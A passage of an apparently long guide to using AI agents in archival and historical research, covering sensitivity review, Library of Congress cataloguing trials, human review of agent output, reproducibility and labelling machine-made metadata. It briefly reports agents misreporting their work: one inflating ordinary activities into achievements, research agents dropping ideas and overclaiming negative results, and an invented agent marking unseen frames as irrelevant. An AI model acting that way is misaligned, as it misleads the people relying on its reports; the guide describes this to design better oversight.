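Under the policy, staff must stop and ask before using AI on records that involve privacy concerns or a donor's restrictions. The first human decision therefore comes before the run, when a disclosure can still be prevented. Afterwards, staff compare the output with the source and correct mistakes and made-up content. They also check for bias and inappropriate assumptions, and confirm names, dates and citations. The policy is a starting point for one archive, and it doesn't specify how much of a large batch staff should compare.

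An agent could sort the records first in a sensitivity review, but it matters which ones people then read. Suppose an archive has 10,000 letters, and 200 of them contain medical details of living people. An agent flags 95% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Staff then have 680 flagged letters to read, of which 490 are harmless. If they read only these, the archive will release the ten letters with medical details that the agent missed.

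An agent could withhold letters provisionally, since a person can release them later, but it shouldn't release any on its own. If a single disclosure would do serious harm, staff need to read every letter in any series likely to contain that kind of information. In lower-risk series, a sample of the letters the agent didn't flag may be enough.

People aren't consistent in deciding what to withhold either, as the state archivist in Cormack and Grossman's example showed. Staff need a written definition of what qualifies and a second opinion on doubtful letters.

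### The Library of Congress experiments

In 2022 the Library of Congress and a contractor, Digirati, began testing how cataloguers and models could share the work of description, with an initial budget of $250,000. The library receives hundreds of new ebooks a day and has a large backlog.

In the first phase, the project tested five tools on about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English, and used the cataloguers' existing records as the correct answers. Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description Final Presentation* describes the tools:

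- GROBID extracts titles, authors and similar details from PDFs, mainly of scientific articles.
- Annif, from the National Library of Finland, assigns subjects.
- spaCy is a general package for analysing text.
- Hugging Face's transformer models use the same basic design as today's large language models.
- A version of spaCy also used the layout of the page.

GROBID proved unreliable and costly. The project also tried GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the first 3,000 words of each book.

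The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, focused on language models from Mistral and Meta. According to the Library of Congress's *Toward Piloting Computational Description Final Presentation*, Meta's models often failed to return data that a program could read. Mistral models that the project had trained further on existing catalogue records gave the best results for every field when tested on 400 other records.

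The accuracy figures differ between accounts. The Library of Congress' *Exploring Computational Description* summarizes the first phase, and a Library web page with the same title covers both phases. The project's leaders, Caroline Saccucci and Abigail Potter, gave other figures in an interview, *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), and a talk, *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* (2025).

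| Account | Titles and authors | Subjects | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress, first phase | Over 95% | Not given | Under 30% |
| Library of Congress, second phase | About 80% for most fields | Lower than other fields | Not given |
| Library of Congress, both phases | About 85% | 50% or less | 50% or less |
| Library of Congress, interview | Below 95% | 35% with Annif, 26% with language models | Lower than subjects |
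| Saccucci and Potter, talk | Up to 99% | Below 50% | Below 50% |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The interview reports F1 scores, and only the Library's own control numbers reached the project's 95% threshold on that measure. The second phase required complete catalogue records from whole books, a harder test than the first phase's extracts. The 99% for titles is a best result, not an expected rate. Still, all the accounts that cover both kinds of field report much better results for titles and authors than for subjects or genre, and the Library concluded that no tool was ready to work without review.

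A title is usually printed in the book, but a subject heading has to come from a list of about 450,000. The 23,000 ebooks had about 26,000 different headings, but only about 1,800 of them appeared three or more times, so the models had few examples of most headings.

Research cited in the first-phase presentation found that cataloguers chose exactly the same headings only about 30% to 50% of the time. However, *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued, and found that the libraries agreed on the underlying topic 93.3% of the time. A test that requires an exact match will therefore count some reasonable headings as errors.

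### Letting cataloguers choose among suggestions

When cataloguers review AI output, a list of suggestions is more useful than a single answer. One early prototype suggested subject headings, along with broader, narrower and related ones. Another looked for the author in the Library's file of established names. The second phase produced a form that showed the draft record beside the ebook, with suggestions, confidence levels and records of similar books. Cataloguers could accept or reject each suggestion.

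Reviewers marked each subject heading as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and left about 250 comments on the wrong ones. Often a heading lacked a place, didn't cover all the places in the book, or had its parts in the wrong order. These labels and comments make headings easier to correct than a plain "no" would.

The form for names would suit the Pascoe project. The models generally identified an author's name well, but the book didn't always contain enough information to show which person in the Library's file the author was. A historian has the same problem with a father and son both called John Pascoe. The software could show both men with their dates and known addresses next to the letter. It should also offer "neither" and "can't tell", or the reviewer may pick whichever man fits better.

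About 12 cataloguers took part in the testing. Those who tried the early prototypes liked seeing the established names and headings, and the passage each suggestion came from. They were less interested in the book summaries, which were sometimes too long, and had mixed opinions of the suggestions. Saccucci had expected the testers to be uneasy about machine learning but found them curious, although they were volunteers. Their reactions don't show whether the suggestions made them faster or more accurate. One interviewee told Schumann and colleagues that the technology might create more work for a while. At the time of the interviews, in early 2024, the Library was still deciding how accurate a record had to be and whether to tell other libraries that a machine had produced it.

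The models in these experiments are now old, but Han (2026), of the University of Illinois, reports persistent problems with subject headings and the web identifiers that go with them. OCLC has added suggested headings and classification numbers to its cataloguing software. According to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*, cataloguers can accept or ignore the suggestions, and their choices help improve later ones. If cataloguers accept headings out of habit, those choices could also influence later suggestions.

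### A review that took 14 minutes

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to review an agent's work. Their agent gathered evidence of what ten medical researchers had achieved since joining a career programme, such as grants, press coverage and new clinical guidelines. It also wrote a one-sentence summary of each benefit to patients or the public. Two staff members who normally do this reporting separately reviewed all 507 findings. For each finding, they opened the source first, then accepted, edited or rejected the finding.

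Both kept 414 of the findings (81.7%), and three quarters of all the findings needed no changes from either. The rate was 96.7% for career histories but 64.9% for benefits to the community, where the agent often presented ordinary activities, such as treating patients, as achievements.

Each reviewer took a median of 14 minutes per researcher. Staff estimated that assembling the same record by hand took 15 hours, but nobody timed it. Another centre has reported about nine hours for a similar profile. With a median of about 45 findings per researcher, 14 minutes allows roughly 19 seconds per finding. That is long enough to reject an irrelevant wedding announcement, as both reviewers did, but not much time to decide whether a researcher's part in a grant was large enough to count.

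The study also suggests what a second reviewer adds. The two reviewers agreed on whether to keep 88% of the findings, but their kappa was only 0.43. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 31. Based on the published percentages, one reviewer rejected about 51 findings and the other about 73. If the more lenient reviewer had worked alone, about 42 findings that the other rejected would have gone into the record. Not all of these were errors, since the reviewers differed on what counted as a completed achievement.

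Almost half of the 93 rejections concerned the source. It was weak in 33 cases and missing in eight, and in four the link was broken or led to the wrong page. A program can detect an empty field, and Arvan and colleagues later wrote a filter that would have caught all the rejected findings without a source. Running it before the review leaves people more time for questions only they can answer.

Neither reviewer added a finding that the agent had missed, but they were judging only its own list, so this doesn't show that it found everything. Nobody measured how many achievements it missed. A separate test measured how many known profile pages it found. For five of the researchers, it found 82%, the same as a person searching without AI. For the other five, it found 76%, compared with 85% for a person using a chat assistant.

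### When the original authors judged the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much harder work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

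The agents handled the technical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. But one agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

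AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but they needed better data or a new approach. A person could have told them which criticism mattered most.

This evidence comes from two papers in one field. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the first model and harness probably weren't the only cause.

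Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether advice during the run would have helped. It would probably have been more useful on the first day, when each agent was about to drop its best idea, than by the sixth, when a reviewer could do little except reject the paper. In the Pascoe job, the agent might read 30 letters, find no mention of insurance, and abandon the question of how the family insured the *Marigold*. A historian would suggest looking in the account books. The specification could tell the agent to show its evidence and ask before it abandons a question.

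### Whether to delegate interpretation at all

Some archivists and historians would keep agents out of interpretation. Under the Valdosta State University Archives policy, AI shouldn't replace human decisions about arrangement, description, context or subject analysis. Finn and Khosrowi's criticism of "instant history" supports a similar position. Humphries, by contrast, expects agents to become good at work that has no single right answer, and Fujimura has already let them choose their own research questions.

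The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether an agent can interpret letters well. That depends on evidence, and the answer may change with the next model. The other is whether an agent can take responsibility for an interpretation. If an article wrongly accuses the Pascoes of smuggling, readers will expect the historian who signed it to explain the error, however good the model was. An agent can therefore suggest interpretations, provided the historian reads the evidence and can defend the ones they publish.

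A critic could fairly object that this leaves the historian with only the checking, after the agent has decided which patterns in 570 documents deserve attention. Cataloguers have a similar worry. *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is*, an article on cataloguing, is sarcastic about Saccucci's statement that people will have to review machine-made records, remarking that she "comfortingly assures us that humans are still necessary, at least for a while". Approving the final text doesn't answer the objection. The historian should also choose the question, read a varied set of letters before opening the report, and write down a provisional answer. If the agent's report differs substantially from that answer, the historian should investigate why.

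### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is a related effect in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. For example, a coder who has already seen the agent's reading of a smudged word is more likely to read it the same way.

A whole report can have the same effect. Someone who has just read one about the family's trade with Lisbon will look for mentions of Lisbon in the letters, and may not notice that most of the letters are about debts.

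Reviewers find it harder to stay alert for errors as an agent makes fewer of them. If 2% of the rows in a table are wrong, the reviewer clicks "accept" 49 times for every correction. After a few hundred rows, clicking can become automatic, especially when the reviewer is tired.

A historian can measure this effect on their own material. Suppose the agent got 40 dates wrong in a set with known answers. The historian divides these 40 at random into two groups of 20 and mixes each group with dates the agent got right. For one group, a colleague sees the agent's answer beside the image and notices 12 of the 20 errors. For the other, the colleague writes down each date before seeing the agent's answer and gets 18 right, which exposes those 18 errors. In this invented example, seeing the answer first lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%. With only 20 errors in each group the estimate is rough,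 but a gap that large would be a good reason to change the procedure.

### What makes review more effective

The simplest improvement is to show the source beside the output, with the relevant line marked. Reviewers who have to find each source themselves, such as reel 9, frame 412, will probably check fewer of them as the day goes on.

Showing reviewers how the agent reached its answer also helps. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants reviewing agents' work noticed more of its errors when they could see a diagram of the steps the agent had taken. They succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence. For the Pascoe table, this means showing the image, the transcription and the row on one screen.

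For names, dates and sums, the reviewer should read the image and type the value before seeing the agent's answer. A program can then compare the two. This takes longer than clicking "accept", so it is best reserved for values that matter to the argument.

Seeded errors, which someone adds deliberately to a copy of the output, show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Suppose a colleague adds 20 wrong values to a copy of the table and keeps a list of them. The historian finds 12 of the 20, along with nine errors that the agent made. If the historian is equally good at finding both kinds, the agent made about

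9 / (12/20) = 15 errors,

and six remain. With only 20 seeded errors, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 23. It could be higher still if the seeded errors were easier to find than the real ones. The colleague can also compare the detection rate in the first and last hour. If it falls, the sessions are too long. Everyone involved has to make sure that the seeded copy never replaces the real table.

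Second readers help most when they work independently. If each of two readers notices 70% of the errors, and they miss different ones by chance, together they find

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%.

A second reader adds much less if both readers miss the same illegible words, or if the second sees the first one's marks and only confirms them. The two should therefore compare notes only after both have finished.

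### A 20-hour budget for the invented job

The historian divides the 20 hours equally between the report and the documents.

In the first ten hours, the historian can review 120 of the report's 200 claims, at five minutes each. The earlier estimate of three minutes was for an average claim, but these take longer because they include the hardest ones. The 120 claims should include every quotation, every interpretation, and every fact that a main conclusion depends on. If time remains, the historian can add facts that the model grader rejected.

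The other 80 claims are routine facts. If the calibrated grader's estimate of about 35 faulty claims in the report is right, and 28 of them are among the 120, then about seven remain among the 80. The historian can use these 80 as working notes but should leave them out of the article until someone has checked them. Checking them would take another four hours, at three minutes each.

The other ten hours are enough for 150 documents at four minutes each. The historian chooses most of them by risk and counts any document that fits two groups only once:

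| Reason for choosing the document | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A main conclusion depends on it | 40 | 2.7 |
| Two models read a name, date or sum differently | 40 | 2.7 |
| The page is faded or damaged | 30 | 2.0 |
| It may concern the wrong Pascoe | 20 | 1.3 |
| Random choice from the rest | 20 | 1.3 |

Suppose 57 of the 570 documents contain a serious error. A random selection of 150 would include about 15 of them. If reviewers instead used signs of risk to choose the 150, and a quarter of those were faulty, they would read about 38 faulty documents in the same ten hours. A reader who notices 80% of the errors would find about 30 of those.

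The 20 random documents are there in case the signs of risk are wrong. If several of them contain serious errors, the historian should stop and look for a cause that the other groups don't cover, such as one clerk's abbreviations. Finding no errors would be reassuring, but up to about 15% of the remaining documents could still be faulty. Measuring the overall error rate requires a larger random sample.

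The historian should begin with the 40 documents behind the main conclusions, because if one of those conclusions fails, the smaller claims that depend on it need no checking. If a colleague can spare an hour, it is best used to independently check the 12 claims that matter most to the argument.

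## Recording the run so that others can check it

Another historian reading the Pascoe article in 2030 might know of a letter on reel 17 that the article doesn't count. The agent may have overlooked the letter or rejected it under the definition, or the author may have removed it by hand. The reader can find out which in a few minutes from the list of frames and the specification, but without them even the author may not be able to tell.

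### What a later reader needs

| Item to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every version of the specification, with dates | What counted as a Pascoe document when the agent read reel 17? |
| Exact model identifier, provider, settings and dates | Which model read the page? |
| Harness, its version and its tools | Could the agent enlarge images or search the web? |
| List of input files | Did the agent have the whole reel, and which scans? |
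| Raw outputs | What did the agent write before anyone corrected it? |
| Trace | Did it open the frame? |
| Reference set and error rates | How often is a date in this table wrong? |
| Approvals, with names | Who accepted the table, and for what use? |

The historian should save the raw outputs before correcting anything, and list the corrections in a separate file. If someone changes £43 to £48 directly in the table, later readers can't tell that the model misread the sum, and they will overestimate its accuracy.

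A small task needs a shorter record. Valdosta State University Archives expects staff to be able to document the tool, the task, the human review and the final edits, which is enough for a batch of draft captions.

### Why running the job again isn't enough

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers. Ferrara explains that they often don't on a company's servers because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the sums. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference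 can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of identical runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Both are small, older models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models the same economics problems five times each, also at temperature zero. On average, the final answer changed about 0.65 times over the five attempts.

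The changes probably occur mostly in doubtful readings, which are the ones another historian would most want to check. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to tokens on different graphics processors. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore transcribe a clear "Pascoe" the same way every time, but may not do so for a smudged name that could be "Pascoe" or "Pearce".

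A rerun that gives the same answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that it rests on the same evidence. Only 52.5% of the answers in Akimitsu's test were correct, and models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer when an irrelevant passage misled them. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir ran their inspection agent ten times on each replication package. Its judgements were 91.4% consistent, but the passages it cited varied more. A second run of the Pascoe job might reach the same conclusion from different letters, which would leave the footnotes in the article unchecked.

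Eventually nobody can rerun the job, because companies withdraw old models, as Google did with the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries tested. They may also change the model behind a name without notice. Ferrara recommends using a dated identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, where the company offers one. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of such versions, but *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet shown how well the company keeps that promise.

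Angermeir and colleagues also tried to repeat published studies. They began with 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and only five did. They partially reproduced two of the five and couldn't reproduce the other three. For most of the articles, then, missing or unusable material, a problem authors can address, ended the attempt before changes in the models could matter.

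### Ferrara's replication package

Ferrara's principle is that readers should be able to see what the researcher asked the model, what it answered and how well it performed, even if they can't run it again. He recommends that the package contain:

- the full text of every prompt, including definitions, examples and any variants used to test the results
- all the code, with software versions and a guide showing which script produces each table and chart
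- the raw output of every call to the model
- the hand-coded sample, the instructions to the coders, and who they were

The article itself should give the model identifier, the dates of access, the settings, and the model's accuracy on items not used to develop the prompts. It should also state which parts of the work used AI and how the researcher handled licensed or sensitive data. More journals now have their own disclosure rules, so authors should check those before submitting.

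Ferrara considers the raw outputs the most important item in a package. His final test is whether a reader without access to the model could reproduce every number in the paper from the saved files. For the Pascoes, that reader could recount the letters to Lisbon from the saved table, but would need the page images to check whether the table is right.

To check a run, others need its output as well as its code. For *Enhanced archival metadata through AI*, researchers deposited the scripts they used to have Claude Sonnet 4 describe 2,263 archival photographs. Others can use scripts like these to follow or adapt the method, but they need the descriptions to check the results.

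Publishing the reference set would let developers train future models on it. Akimitsu published the design, grading rules, code and results, but shares the problems and solutions only with researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them. A historian who plans to test later models on the same letters could do the same.

### Open-weight models and what they cost

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, in the form of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A researcher can store the file and run the same model in ten years. Ferrara considers this a full solution to the problem of withdrawn models. It also mostly solves the problem of varying answers, provided that the researcher always takes the most probable token and keeps the same hardware and software. Another researcher with a different graphics processor may still get slightly different results.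 The developers often don't release the training data, so readers may be unable to find out whether it included a published edition of the letters.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they often lag behind the best commercial ones, and Ferrara finds the gap noticeable for handwriting. The gap depends on the task, though. In Akimitsu's test, open-weight and closed models were equally accurate on average, and the open-weight ones cost less per correct answer.

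The historian should test both kinds of model on the reference set. For a single article, it makes sense to use the more accurate model and save its outputs. An open-weight model is the better choice if an archive will add to the same index every year for a decade, since a change of model halfway through could look like a change in the records. A slightly higher error rate may be worth accepting to keep the same model, as long as the model still meets the pass mark.

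### Paradata

Archivists use the term paradata for information about how someone made or processed a record, including the procedures and tools used and the people who carried out the work (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023). For example, the paradata for a letter's date, which is itself metadata, would include the fact that a model read the date from the image and an archivist confirmed it. The definition comes from InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project that runs from 2021 to 2026. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, describes the project's goal as using AI to keep trustworthy public records available and accessible.

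The project advises preserving paradata as evidence. AIIM's *Paradata* explains that an organization needs a record of what the technology did and evidence that the organization acted in a legally defensible way. RIMPA (2025), summarizing the research, recommends recording, throughout a tool's life, why and how it was used, who used it, and what the results were.

A trace shows that the agent opened frame 412, but not why the archive chose that agent, who judged 90% accuracy acceptable, or what alternatives staff rejected. Staff have to write down these decisions, with their reasons, when they make them, because later they will remember mainly the reasons that turned out well.

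### Marking machine-made description

An archive might also put the agent's descriptions of the Pascoe letters in its finding aid. Most users of the finding aid will never see the article or the replication package, so the descriptions need their own label.

Many archives encode finding aids in a standard format called EAD. TS-EAS, the committee responsible for EAD and related standards, explains in *Transparency in Descriptive Practices* that these standards have no special element for AI, and recommends using existing ones. In *Use of an AI Automation Tool to Generate or Enhance Description*, the committee says the archive should name the tool where it lists its rules for description, then add a dated entry to the maintenance history with "machine" as the type of agent. If the tool wrote only some parts, each of those parts should point to these statements. A reader can then see, for example,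 that a model drafted the summary of a letter but an archivist wrote the history of the family.

Library catalogues use another format, MARC, which has had a field for this since 2012. Library of Congress' *883* (2020) explains that field 883 links to another field and records whether a machine generated that field fully, partly or not at all. It can also give the process, the date, the responsible institution, an expected end date for the data, and the institution's confidence in the process, from 0 to 1. A value of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that people found 90% of the headings correct. The field has no place for a reviewer's name. If an archivist approves a fully machine-generated heading without changing it, the heading still counts as fully machine-generated, and the archive has to record the approval somewhere else.

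American University Library (2025) labels every record that contains AI-generated metadata and publishes a list of the 13 types of field that may include it. Staff review every title, description and subject, and check other fields using samples and the tool's confidence scores. Readers can email corrections.

Labels can disappear when records move. Harvard's undated draft guide, *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, tells cataloguers to verify everything the tool added and to remove its general note before they share a record with WorldCat, a catalogue used by many libraries. A person has checked the record by then, but if the tool later turns out to have a systematic fault, libraries that copied the record won't know that it is affected. Keeping the label and adding "reviewed by a cataloguer" would avoid this.

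To be able to withdraw the agent's text, the archive needs to keep it separate from its own and put a run number in every label. If the archive discovers that one run treated John Pascoe and his son as the same man, it can then find every description from that run, hide the names until someone checks them, and restore any earlier text. Software can help, as in the library system documented in Ex Libris' *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*, where AI-generated data doesn't overwrite the library's own data by default. TS-EAS also warns that labels take effort to keep accurate, and suggests a policy on when to replace them.

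These practices are still changing. A task group of the PCC, a cataloguing cooperative, submitted its final report on AI in October 2025. The Digital Humanities Institute's *Unpacking the DAIMS (Developing AI Metadata Standards) Cultural Collections Project* describes a University of Leeds project to develop metadata standards for AI. An archive that starts now should choose labels that a program can find and convert later.

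### How much of the trace to keep

A trace that contains only text needs little storage. At about two kilobytes each, the 80,000 records of the microfilm job take up 160 megabytes. If the harness also saves a two-megabyte copy of every page image, the total rises to about 80 gigabytes, and a hundred such jobs would need eight terabytes. If the archive already preserves the scans, the trace can instead give each file's name and checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

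Privacy is harder to protect, because the trace covers every page the agent read, including those it rejected. This hardly matters for merchants of the 1780s, but if an agent sorted 20th-century hospital letters for a sensitivity review, the trace could contain the medical details the archive decided to withhold. A trace may also contain passwords or staff members' private comments.

Copyright can restrict the raw outputs too. Ferrara advises leaving licensed material out of the package and explaining how to get access to it. If the licence also covers transcriptions, readers without access can't carry out his final test, and the article should say so.

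The archive should still keep the trace after the run ends, since it may be the only evidence of a skipped page or a forbidden upload. It can publish a short run record, keep the full trace under restricted access, and set a date to review whether the trace is still needed. If the public record includes the trace's checksum, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has changed the trace. If the archive has to shorten the trace, it should discard the model's comments on its own work first and keep the tool calls and errors longest.

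### A run record for the invented job

All names, dates and results in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Pascoe search, run P2, 14–20 September 2026 |
| People | A. Carne, historian; S. Lowe, second coder; R. Hale, archivist |
| Specification | Version 1.1, frozen 10 September. Version 1.0 (pilot) didn't include documents that name only the *Marigold*'s captain. |
| Model | example-model-2026-08-20, from the developer's own service; temperature not adjustable |
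| Harness and tools | Example Harness 4.2; image viewer and Python; no web access; could write only to the results folder |
| Inputs | Original scans of reels 1–40, 40,000 frames; file names and checksums in the package |
| Raw outputs | Saved unedited; corrections in a separate file with initials and dates |
| Trace | About 80,000 records; restricted copy at the archive, for review in 2036; checksum in the package |
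| Known fault | Reel 22, frames 310–340: the agent marked them "no" without seeing them. Carne had them read again on 21 September. |
| Search | 600 pages flagged, 570 relevant (precision 95%). Recall about 88% (interval 67% to 98%), from 1,000 random unflagged pages. |
| Reference set | 100 random letters, coded by Carne and Lowe from the images before they saw the output; available on request |
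| Correct entries | Year 97, place 96, full date 90, all people named 82 |
| Approved uses | Index of places. Not approved: index of names, or chart of letters per year, without further checking. |
| Report | Carne checked 120 of 200 claims and left the other 80 out of the article. |
| Approvals | Hale: use of the AI service, 1 September. Carne: table, 28 September; article, 30 October. |
| Can others repeat it? | Counts and charts: yes, from the saved table. Search and transcription: not exactly, so the package contains the original outputs. |
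| Corrections | To R. Hale, quoting run P2 and the reel and frame |
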